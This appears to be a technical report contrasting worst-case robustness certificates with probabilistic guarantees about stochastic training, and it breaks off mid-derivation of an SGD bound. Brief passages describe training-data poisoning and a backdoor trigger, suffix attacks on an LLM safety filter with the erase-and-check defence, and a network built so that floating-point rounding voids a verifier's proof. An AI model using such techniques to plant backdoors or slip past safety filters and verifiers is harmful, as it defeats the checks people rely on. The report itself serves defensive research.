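# Worst-case certified robustness and guarantees about stochastic training

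## What does each kind of guarantee promise?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a stated property of a machine-learning model survives every change in a stated set. Usually, the property is that an image classifier gives the same answer however an attacker alters the pixels within a small limit. An analysis of stochastic training is a proof about where a run of the random process that produces the model tends to go, whether on average, with high probability, or in the long run. Certificates come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, while analyses of training belong to optimization theory and probability.

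### Models, training and attacks

A model is a function f(x; θ) from an input x to an output, where θ is the vector of parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on one example, and training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over a dataset D.

The standard method of search is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm draws one example, or a small batch, at random. It computes the gradient of the loss on that draw alone, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

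θ ← θ − η g

Here g is the gradient estimate and η is the step size. An exact gradient would need a pass over the whole dataset, so training uses g, which takes less compute but is noisy. A seed ω determines the random choices in a run, mainly the initial parameters and the order of the data. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds usually finish with different parameters.

In a test-time perturbation, an attacker changes an input to the trained model, which leaves θ unchanged. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, which changes θ and can therefore affect every later prediction. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to cause misclassifications of the attacker's choosing. It also describes a lane-detection system with a hidden trigger, which can misread the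 lane markings when a traffic cone comes into view.

A very small example has all of these parts. The dataset is the four numbers 0, 1, 1, 2. The model has one parameter, a threshold θ, and labels an input x positive if x exceeds θ. The loss on a data point z is ½(θ − z)², whose gradient is θ − z, so the SGD step becomes

θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηz

Each step moves the threshold a fraction η of the way towards the point drawn. Suppose η = 0.1, the threshold starts at θ = 0, and each draw picks one of the four points with equal probability, so the value 1 comes up half the time. If the first two draws are 2 and then 0, the threshold goes to 0.2 and then to 0.18. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.2, so the same two points produce a different model. The gradient of the average loss is θ − 1, so the only critical point (a parameter setting where that gradient is zero) is θ = 1. The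 test point is x = 1.8, and the property of interest is that the model labels it positive.

In this report, ε is the radius of a perturbation set and η is the step size, which many papers write as α or γ. Differential privacy limits how much replacing one training record can change the probabilities of a randomized algorithm's outputs. Its usual definition allows the probability of any set of outputs to grow by a factor of at most e raised to the privacy loss, plus a small additive allowance. This report writes the privacy loss as ε_DP because papers commonly call it ε, and Sosnin and colleagues use ε for both the privacy loss and the radius.

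### Every perturbation in the set

A certificate for test-time perturbations is a statement with "for every" in front. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write it in the form

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′; θ) ≥ 0

They first rearrange the network so that it outputs the original label's score minus each label's score. If none of these differences is negative anywhere in the set, no input in the set gives another label a higher score than the original. The double bars denote a distance, commonly the largest change to any single coordinate, so for an image ε limits the change to each pixel. The parameters θ are constants throughout.

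*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) expresses the same claim as a requirement that the smallest score difference over the perturbation set be above zero. Neither version involves probability. A single bad input makes the claim false, however unlikely that input is, so even a million random tests without a failure would not prove it.

An algorithm that looks for such proofs is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true property. It is easy to achieve one without the other. An algorithm that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but not complete. Szász and colleagues point out that an attack program that searches for a bad input and reports "safe" when it finds none is complete, because it cannot find a bad input when none exists. It is unsound because it may miss one that does exist. Certificates require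 a sound method. If that method is incomplete, its failure to certify an input is not by itself evidence that the input is vulnerable.

Suppose a training run in the threshold example ends at some value θ. The test-time questions are whether x′ > θ for every x′ within ε of 1.8, and how large ε can grow before the answer changes.

For poisoned training data the statement has the same shape, but what varies is the dataset. Let M(D, ω) be the parameters that training produces from dataset D with seed ω, and let 𝒯(D) be the perturbation set, which now consists of datasets. Sosnin and colleagues seek to prove, in this notation, that

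for every D′ in 𝒯(D): property P holds for M(D′, ω)

They consider three kinds of change to up to n examples: moving them by a bounded amount, removing them, and replacing them with arbitrary new points. Their formula has no ω because they assume the same initial parameters, data order, step size, batch size and number of steps for every dataset. Writing ω explicitly shows that the proof is for one seed. They note that their method can relax these assumptions, though this takes more computation and loosens the bounds.

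In the example, an attacker might shift each of the four training points by up to ε, or replace one of them. The run still draws from the same sequence of positions. Does the final threshold stay below 1.8 for every dataset the attacker can make?

Some certificates are probabilistic, such as those from randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent answer. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, compares these methods separately from deterministic ones because their certificates differ in meaning. The probability in a smoothing certificate comes from the noise that the certifier samples around the input, not from the random seed of the training run.

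### A probability over seeds

An analysis of training turns this arrangement around. The objective stays fixed, whether it is the average loss over one dataset or over one distribution from which examples keep arriving, and the seed varies according to known probabilities. A typical statement about a run of T steps is

the probability, over ω, that M(D, ω) lies in region R is at least 1 − δ

where R is a set of parameter values, for instance those whose loss is close to the minimum, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Theorems of this family come in three main strengths.

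Many guarantees about stochastic training bound an expectation, the average of some error over all seeds. This average can be low even if a few runs go very badly. If 999 runs in 1,000 finish with error 0 and the other finishes with error 1,000, the expected error is 1, though no run has that error. The thesis *Formal guarantees for heuristic optimization algorithms used in machine learning* (2022) stresses that bounds in expectation do not rule out extremely bad outcomes. This matters in deep learning, where training can take so long that practitioners often do only one run.

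A high-probability bound applies to a single training run. Zhu, Heath and Mitra (2026), in *High-Probability Convergence of SGD via Batched Updates*, aim for a bound e(T, δ) on the final error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Any expectation bound gives a weak version through Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative error exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. If the expected error is 0.01 and the tolerated failure probability is one in a million, this allows an error of 10,000, which is too large to be useful for most purposes. Madden, Dall'Anese and Becker (2020), in *High-probability Convergence Bounds for Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, therefore look for bounds that grow with the logarithm of 1/δ, which is only about 14 for the same failure probability. Repeating the run and keeping the best result can also strengthen the guarantee,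 but it multiplies the computation needed for training and adds the work of comparing the results. The logarithmic bounds also need the stronger assumption that the noise in the stochastic gradient g is rarely very large, whereas a bound in expectation can hold without any assumption about such rare, large errors.

Almost-sure convergence means that a training run, if continued forever, converges with probability one over the choice of seed. Liu and Yuan (2022), who derive rates for this kind of convergence in *On Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Gradient Methods*, explain its appeal as the assurance that any instantiation of the algorithm would converge with probability one. Some runs may still fail to converge, just as a fair coin could in principle land heads forever, but all such runs together have probability zero. The guarantee concerns the limit, so on its own it gives no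 bound on the error at step 10,000. It implies that for any tolerance and any δ > 0, there is some number of steps after which the error is within tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ, but it doesn't give that number.

When the step size stays constant, a run of SGD may never settle at a point, so it is more useful to study how the run divides its time. In *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) study the average share of steps that SGD spends in each region as the number of steps grows without limit. They observe that the basic expectation bounds imply that a run spends nearly all its time where the gradient is small, but those bounds don't determine which critical points it visits most.

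For the threshold θ, we can ask what its expected value is after 100 steps and how likely it is to be below 1.8 then. We can also ask whether θ converges as the steps continue and, if it does not, what fraction of the time it spends above 1.8.

### What each statement holds fixed

| Statement | What varies | What stays fixed | Form of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time certificate | The input, within ε | The trained parameters θ | True for every input in the set |
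| Training-data certificate | The dataset, within the perturbation set | The seed and the training settings | True for every dataset in the set |
| Bound in expectation | The seed | The objective, step sizes and number of steps | The average error is at most a stated value |
| High-probability bound | The seed | The objective, step sizes and number of steps | The error is at most a stated value, except with probability δ |
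| Almost-sure convergence | The seed | The objective and the rule for step sizes | The run converges in the limit, with probability one |
| Long-run distribution | The seed | The objective and a constant step size | The run spends a stated share of its time in a region |

A test-time certificate covers only one trained model, and certification results can vary widely between models that differ only in their training seed. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks of identical design on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The networks' accuracies were almost equal, with a mean of 99.468% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then gave a leading verifier five minutes per image to prove, for 100 test images, that changing each pixel by up to 0.007 could not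 alter the label. The verifier succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation across seeds of 28.9 percentage points.

The study is preliminary, with ten seeds and a single architecture. Some of the contrast comes from its design, because Le and Cao stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, which by itself keeps the accuracies close together. On a second dataset, images of the surface of Mars, the largest standard deviation in certified robustness was smaller, at 11.8 points. Even so, a certificate for the network from one seed was a poor guide to the robustness of networks from other seeds.

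Certificates usually also assume fixed, exact arithmetic. In the formula, θ and f are exact and real-valued, but a deployed network computes with rounded numbers, often in an order that varies between machines or runs. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for the exact network can be unsound for the deployed one.

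The table lists what each guarantee holds fixed, but this leaves two questions open. If the threshold stays below 1.8 for every dataset the attacker can make, given one order of draws, what follows for other orders? And if it stays below 1.8 for 99% of orders on the original data, what follows once the attacker has changed a point?

### Why "robust" and "converges" blur together

The word "robust" has no settled meaning. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on robustness standards under the EU AI Act, finds that in computer vision alone it has been used to mean accuracy on held-out data, generalization across domains, and resistance to attack. According to the paper, the existing harmonised standard on neural networks defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. Under a definition that broad, a training method that gives similar results from any seed is also robust,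 and a convergence theorem looks like a robustness result.

"Converges" can also mean more than one thing. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs that an attack program has altered to raise the loss, so it contains two searches, an inner one for harmful inputs and an outer one for parameters. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) introduces a measure of "convergence quality" for the inner search and reports that better quality late in training goes with better robustness. It also offers a theoretical guarantee that the overall procedure converges. The reported link is between robustness and the quality of the attacks used in training, and it is an empirical finding, not a certificate. Because the abstract uses both senses of convergence, a reader could easily conclude that convergence of training delivers robustness.

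Guarantees about stochastic training can also borrow the vocabulary of certified robustness. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) describes its theorem as a "convergence certificate" that applies with probability 1 to any instantiation of the algorithm. The wording is accurate, but it sounds much like "for every perturbation in the set". Here the instantiations are random seeds, the theorem may fail on a set of seeds with probability zero, and the objective is fixed.

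Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, propose a fix for the vagueness of "robust" that works for both words. They define robustness by four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier whose changes might disturb it, a limited domain of changes, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. "The threshold model is robust" specifies none of these. Two sentences that specify all four are "The label of 1.8 stays positive for every shift of the input by at most 0.1, with θ fixed at its trained value" and "The final θ lies within 0.5 of 1 for at least 95% of seeds, on the data 0, 1, 1, 2". Both can be checked by calculation, but the two calculations have little in common.

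## What does certifying a trained model prove?

Suppose training leaves the threshold at θ = 1.0, so the model labels an input x′ positive when its score, x′ − 1.0, is above zero. An attacker who can move the test point x = 1.8 by at most ε can lower it to 1.8 − ε, so the score stays positive for every ε below 0.8. At ε = 0.8 the input can reach 1.0, where the label changes, so the certified radius is exactly 0.8.

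For a neural network, the same proof requires the lowest score difference over a set of inputs that each have thousands of coordinates. Finding that minimum exactly usually takes too much computation, so a verifier calculates a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, so is the minimum, and no input in the set changes the label. Verifiers differ mainly in how close their bound is to the true minimum and how much computation they use.

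### Passing intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation gives the bound that takes the least computation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes it for networks that alternate linear and ReLU layers. A linear layer computes weighted sums, z = Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the constants. A ReLU layer turns every negative value into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The weights are exact numbers, and only the input varies.

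Let c be the vector of midpoints of the input intervals and r the vector of their half-widths, which all equal ε at the start. After a linear layer, the intervals have

midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are there because the worst input raises every coordinate with a positive weight and lowers every coordinate with a negative one. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it sends an interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

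Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.1. The first layer computes z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + 0.1. The midpoints are 0.7 and −0.1 and the half-widths are 0.3 and 0.2, so z₁ lies in [0.4, 1.0] and z₂ in [−0.3, 0.1]. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and turns the second into [0, 0.1]. If the final score is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), it is at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. This lower bound is positive, which completes the certificate. The bound is exact, since the input (0.4, 0.4) gives a score of 0.3.

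The method is less successful with the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1

for x between 0 and 0.2. The two ReLU terms cancel, so f(x) is always 0.1. But interval propagation gives each term the interval [0, 0.2] and then combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second. The result is [−0.1, 0.3], which includes negative scores, so a true property goes unproved. No single x makes one copy of ReLU(x) equal 0 and the other 0.2, but separate intervals carry no record of that dependence. The method is sound, because its intervals always contain the true values, and it is incomplete.

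### Linear bounds and case splitting

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the input. The verifier first finds an interval [l, u] for the value z that enters a ReLU. If l is at least 0, then ReLU(z) is simply z, and if u is at most 0, it is 0. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

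s z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where the slope s can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts from the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a lower bound on the score that is linear in the input. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, because each coordinate goes to one end of its interval. For f on [0, 0.2], both ReLUs equal x, the terms cancel, and CROWN returns exactly 0.1.

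If x ranges over [−0.2, 0.2] instead, both ReLUs are unstable. The upper line is 0.5x + 0.1, so the lower bound on the score is sx − (0.5x + 0.1) + 0.1 = (s − 0.5)x. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a minimum of −0.1, which is no better than intervals. The best slope, s = 0.5, gives 0, though the true value is still 0.1.

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. When x ≥ 0, both ReLUs in the example equal x, and when x ≤ 0, both equal 0. The score is 0.1 in both cases, which together cover every input. On a larger network, the verifier calculates a linear bound for each case, and a positive bound proves the property for that case. If the verifier finds an actual input with a negative score, the property is false. If neither happens, it picks another unstable ReLU and splits again. The procedure must end because once every ReLU in a case has a fixed sign, the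 network is linear there and its minimum is easy to compute exactly. This makes the method complete, but k unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion for k = 30.

Mixed-integer programming hands the same search to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The solver then minimises the score over all the variables together.

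No known algorithm avoids this growth in every case. Kaulen and colleagues note that computing the exact minimum is NP-hard, so an algorithm that always solved it in time polynomial in the network's size would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable. In practice, researchers stop a complete verifier after a time limit and count any unresolved image as uncertified, so the published figures depend on the limit as well as the network.

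Networks trained in the usual ways often reach that limit. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports a test of this on adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, one such network correctly classified 73.26% of the test images under a standard suite of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 2/255. A branch-and-bound verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, certified just 1.2% of the first 500 images. At a radius of 8/255, it certified none. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tested five adversarially trained networks, and for each, their verifier failed on all of the first ten images it tried.

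As Mu and Lim (2025) explain in *Get Global Guarantees*, certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness, and the share of images that withstand an attack is an upper bound, since a better attack might break more of them. For the network at 2/255, these bounds are roughly 1% and 73%, so its true robustness could be anywhere in between.

### Training a network to be certifiable

Researchers can narrow that gap by changing how they train the network. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any input in the perturbation set produces. This is as hard to compute as the lowest score, but it lies between two quantities that a computer can evaluate:

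loss at the input an attack finds ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the verifier's bounds

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated steps that raise the loss, and after each step it moves the input back into the perturbation set if it has strayed outside. A low value there is not a proof. Certified training minimises the right-hand side, so whenever it brings that side down to some value, the worst-case loss can be no higher. (Whether a training run gets it low at all is a separate problem in optimization.)

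Training with interval bounds has produced better networks than training with tighter bounds, even though interval bounds are the loosest in common use. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work with a likely explanation, that tighter relaxations make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise. Interval training still needs care, so it typically starts with ε near zero and raises it gradually. In the original version, the weight also shifts from the ordinary loss to the bound.

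Pure interval training lowers accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). In a 2025 benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues use for comparison, it reached 67.49% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, while the adversarially trained network that was hard to certify reached 88.23%.

Most recent methods therefore mix the two sides of the inequality. MTL-IBP minimises

α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack)

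and α can be surprisingly small. In the experiments of *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* it was 0.004 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. SABR, another method, computes interval bounds only over a small box around the input that an attack found. Neither loss is a true upper bound on the worst case any longer. This does no harm to the final certificates, which come from a sound verifier that runs on the finished network and makes no use of the training loss.

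Two methods from 2026 train a new network to imitate a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network, and use interval bounds to keep the new network certifiable. In CC-Dist, the new network copies the teacher's internal features, while in AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, it copies the probabilities the teacher assigns to each class.

### Certified accuracies in 2026, and a dispute about them

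The table gives recent results for perturbations that change each colour value by at most the stated radius (the ℓ∞ norm). A radius of 2/255 is two brightness levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The AD-CERT and SortNet figures come from Melis and colleagues, and the CC-Dist figures come from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. The figures marked "retuned" come from Kaulen and colleagues, who searched for better settings for older methods.

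| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.59 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 81.96 | 64.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |
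| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval training, retuned | 52.59 | 35.09 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75 | 30.67 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 28.19 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 43.86 | 27.61 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 28.62 | 14.12 |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes and the reduced ImageNet has 1,000, so even low figures on them are far above chance. Unlike the others, SortNet has an architecture that guarantees no output score can move further than the largest change to any input value, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If the winning score leads by m, it stays ahead under any perturbation with ε below m/2, because the winning score can fall by at most ε and a rival score can rise by at most ε. SortNet leads clearly at 8/255 but trails on the other benchmarks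 where Melis and colleagues list it.

For certifiably trained networks, the upper and lower bounds on true robust accuracy are close together. CC-Dist at 8/255 has 36.40% accuracy under attack and 35.05% certified accuracy, so a stronger attack or verifier could change either figure by at most 1.35 percentage points. Its certified accuracy is therefore limited mainly by the network itself, not by the verifier.

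Kaulen and colleagues argue that much of the apparent progress between methods comes from uneven tuning. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers publish only one combination. They propose comparing whole Pareto fronts, the sets of settings at which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They ran 300 trials per method on each benchmark and found that older methods had often been far from their best. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP, published in 2020, improved from 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy to 76.78% and 59.86%. At 8/255, every method they tested contributed to the combined front, including plain interval training, and they conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

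The TinyImageNet results support their case. AD-CERT had the highest certified accuracy in its own comparison, at 28.19%, but MTL-IBP, a method from 2024, reaches 30.67% once retuned, with almost the same clean accuracy. The comparison between the two teacher-based methods, AD-CERT and CC-Dist, is even more sensitive to tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their separately published certified accuracies differ by about half a point. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist with their own teacher and the settings they used for AD-CERT, its certified accuracy was 59.80% instead of 64.60%, and the gap grew to 5.40 points. They acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might reduce the gap.

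The retuned figures have a weakness too, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, a common practice in the field that they call clearly problematic. When they reran the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training set held back for choosing settings, the fronts at 2/255 were worse for every method. Some of this drop may come from training on fewer images, but the table's figures are probably still somewhat optimistic for images that played no part in the tuning.

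Computing time is another limit. Apart from SortNet, the networks in the table have only seven layers. On the reduced ImageNet, training a CC-Dist network took about four days and certifying it about twelve, each on a single graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the final fronts unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend designing networks that are quick to verify rather than spending ever more time on the last few images.

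### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works on much larger models because it doesn't require analyzing the network's internals. The tutorial *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes how it turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which gives x the label that f outputs most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a deployed system must run f on many noisy copies of each input and return the most common label.

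If the winning label has probability p, greater than one half, the answer cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Length here means straight-line distance, the ℓ2 norm. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. Delattre and Cao give a slightly more general formula that also uses the runner-up's probability. It reduces to this one when the runner-up receives all the remaining votes.

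The proof shows that, among all classifiers f that give the winning label with probability p at x, the one most vulnerable to a move of length d has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. For this classifier, the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), and for every other classifier it stays at least that high. In the example, a move of 0.3 can lower the probability from 0.9 to no less than 0.75, and only a move of at least 0.64 can lower it to one half.

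The threshold model is a worst case because its boundary is a single point on a line. With θ = 1.0, x = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, the boundary is 1.6 standard deviations from x, so p = Φ(1.6), or about 0.945. The certified radius is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which matches the direct calculation exactly. For classifiers with curved boundaries, the true radius is often larger than the certified one.

The exact value of p is unknown for a real network, so the certifier estimates it from random draws and uses the lower end of a confidence interval. With a failure probability of 0.001, this lower bound exceeds p at most once in a thousand uses on average. If the bound does not exceed p, the guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, including any that an attacker chooses with full knowledge of the network.

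The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p at that confidence is about 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed 1.60 when σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the maximum is 1.91, an increase of less than a fifth for ten times the computation. Delattre and Cao put the usual requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input. More noise gives larger radii but lower clean accuracy.

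In return, f can be almost any classifier. One system runs each noisy image through an off-the-shelf diffusion model to remove the noise, then through an off-the-shelf vision transformer. It needed no retraining and was among the strongest certified classifiers on full-size ImageNet. But its ℓ2 radii are hard to compare with the figures in the table. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, or 150,528 values. An attacker who changes them all equally within an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 can change each by only about 0.4 of a brightness level. The smoothing certificate therefore covers larger changes concentrated in a few pixels but only much smaller ones spread over the whole image.

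### Language models

Text lacks an obvious perturbation set. Changing a pixel by one level is a small change, but replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Delattre and Cao also explain why bounds that work for image networks fail on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Self-attention, the operation that combines information across a text, multiplies the input by itself, so no fixed constant limits how much a change in the input can change the output. Researchers have built variants that have such a constant, but it grows with the length of the text, and the bounds are vacuous for texts of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that these models process).

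A certificate is possible for a narrower property. Erase-and-check, a 2024 method that the tutorial covers, protects a safety filter that classifies prompts as harmful or safe before they reach a language model. The attacker takes a harmful prompt and appends up to d tokens to disguise it. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then on versions with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to d. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful. One of those versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter classifies that prompt as harmful, the procedure rejects it with any suffix of up to d tokens.

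The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on undisguised harmful prompts. Checking for a suffix attack takes only d + 1 runs of the filter. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of runs grows very quickly. A 100-token prompt with up to three erasures has 166,751 versions to check, and each extra version is another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. The certificate does not cover paraphrased attacks, and it applies to the filter's decision, not to what the language model would write if a prompt got through.

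### Do the assumptions hold?

A norm ball describes many real attacks poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change a point on the border between black and white by 255 brightness levels, about 32 times the larger CIFAR-10 radius, though a viewer would see the same picture. Stickers, glare and changes of camera angle also fall outside the ball. Mu and Lim similarly argue that formal verification often starts from a problem statement that omits some real perturbations.

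Defenders of norm balls can reply that robustness within the ball is a minimum requirement. A change of two brightness levels is practically invisible, so a classifier that fails under it is defective even if it resists other changes. Certificates can also cover other sets, such as all rotations of up to five degrees, provided a verifier can bound the scores over them. But the designer still has to specify the set in advance, and an attacker can go outside it.

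Others object that the worst case is too strict. In *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prefer to measure the probability that a prediction stays correct under random perturbations, since many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. This measure suits sensor noise better than a deliberate attacker, who does not choose perturbations at random. It also requires someone to choose a distribution of perturbations and a tolerable failure rate. Their benchmark still gives a practical reason to train against the worst case. Across 222 models, adversarial training usually improved both kinds of robustness more than methods aimed at the probabilistic kind, although those methods kept higher clean accuracy.

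A certified accuracy of 64% on CIFAR-10 means that a verifier produced proofs for about 6,400 of the 10,000 test images. Those proofs do not cover new images, for which the 64% is only a statistical estimate. If the test images are a random sample of what the system will encounter, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, but repeated tuning on the same images makes that margin unreliable. The estimate may no longer apply if the camera or the season changes.

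A system can avoid the problem by certifying each input as it arrives. Interval propagation is fast enough for this because it takes only about twice the computation of an ordinary prediction, but a branch-and-bound search that runs for several minutes is too slow. The certificate proves only that the label is stable. A new image, unlike a test image, has no known right answer to check the label against, so a confidently wrong prediction can receive a valid certificate.

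The arithmetic is a more technical gap, and it can invalidate a proof completely. The rounding that turns 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ into 0 can also reverse the sign of a certified score. Consider

(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ − 0.25

for x between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic it equals x − 0.25, which is never below 0.25, so a verifier can certify it as positive. In single precision, the numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so x + 2²⁴ rounds back to 2²⁴ and the computed score is −0.25 for every x in the range. Every input in the certified set gets the wrong sign.

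A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It then obtains the interval [−0.25, 1.75] for this score and correctly does not certify it. This protection holds only for the precision and order of operations that the verifier assumed. If the deployed program computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first, the score is correct again. Constants this large are rare in ordinary networks, where rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when the certified margin is also close to zero. However, an attacker who supplies the network can deliberately include such constants.

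## What is proved about a training run of finite length?

After 100 steps of SGD with η = 0.1, the threshold in the running example has an expected value of 0.99997, almost exactly at the critical point θ = 1. Individual runs still differ, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 across seeds, because every new draw moves the threshold. Both figures come from solving the recursion exactly, which is possible because the loss is a parabola. No such solution exists for a neural network, so researchers assume a few general properties of the loss and the noise, and prove a bound for every training problem that has them.

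### Deriving the standard bound

F(θ) is the average loss and ∇F(θ) is its gradient. F does not have to be convex (bowl-shaped), so it can have many minima and saddle points. The proof requires three assumptions.

1. F is L-smooth: moving the parameters by a distance d changes the gradient by at most Ld.
2. The stochastic gradient gₜ is unbiased, so its average over the draw at step t is ∇F(θₜ).
3. The average squared distance between gₜ and ∇F(θₜ) is at most σ².

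Smoothness limits how far the loss can rise above its tangent:

F(θ′) ≤ F(θ) + ∇F(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

An SGD step has θ′ − θ = −ηgₜ, so

F(θₜ₊₁) ≤ F(θₜ) − η ∇F(θₜ)·gₜ + (Lη²/2)‖gₜ‖²

Now average over the draw at step t, writing Eₜ for that average. The product ∇F(θₜ)·gₜ averages to ‖∇F(θₜ)‖², and ‖gₜ‖² averages to at most ‖∇F(θₜ)‖² + σ². This gives

Eₜ[F(θₜ₊₁)] ≤ F(θₜ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇F(θₜ)‖² + Lη²σ²/2

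If η ≤ 1/L, the bracket is at least one half, and rearranging gives

(η/2)‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ F(θₜ) − Eₜ[F(θₜ₊₁)] + Lη²σ²/2

The last move is to average over all seeds and add up the T inequalities. Each intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. Their difference is at most Δ, the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. Dividing by ηT/2 gives

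average over T steps of E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ²

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved a version that also allows the step size to change during the run. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second term, which Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the noise floor in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, does not depend on T, so longer training alone cannot remove it when the step size is constant.

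In the threshold example, L = 1, σ² = 0.5 and Δ = 0.5. For 100 steps at η = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, about twice the exact average of 0.078.

A larger η reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

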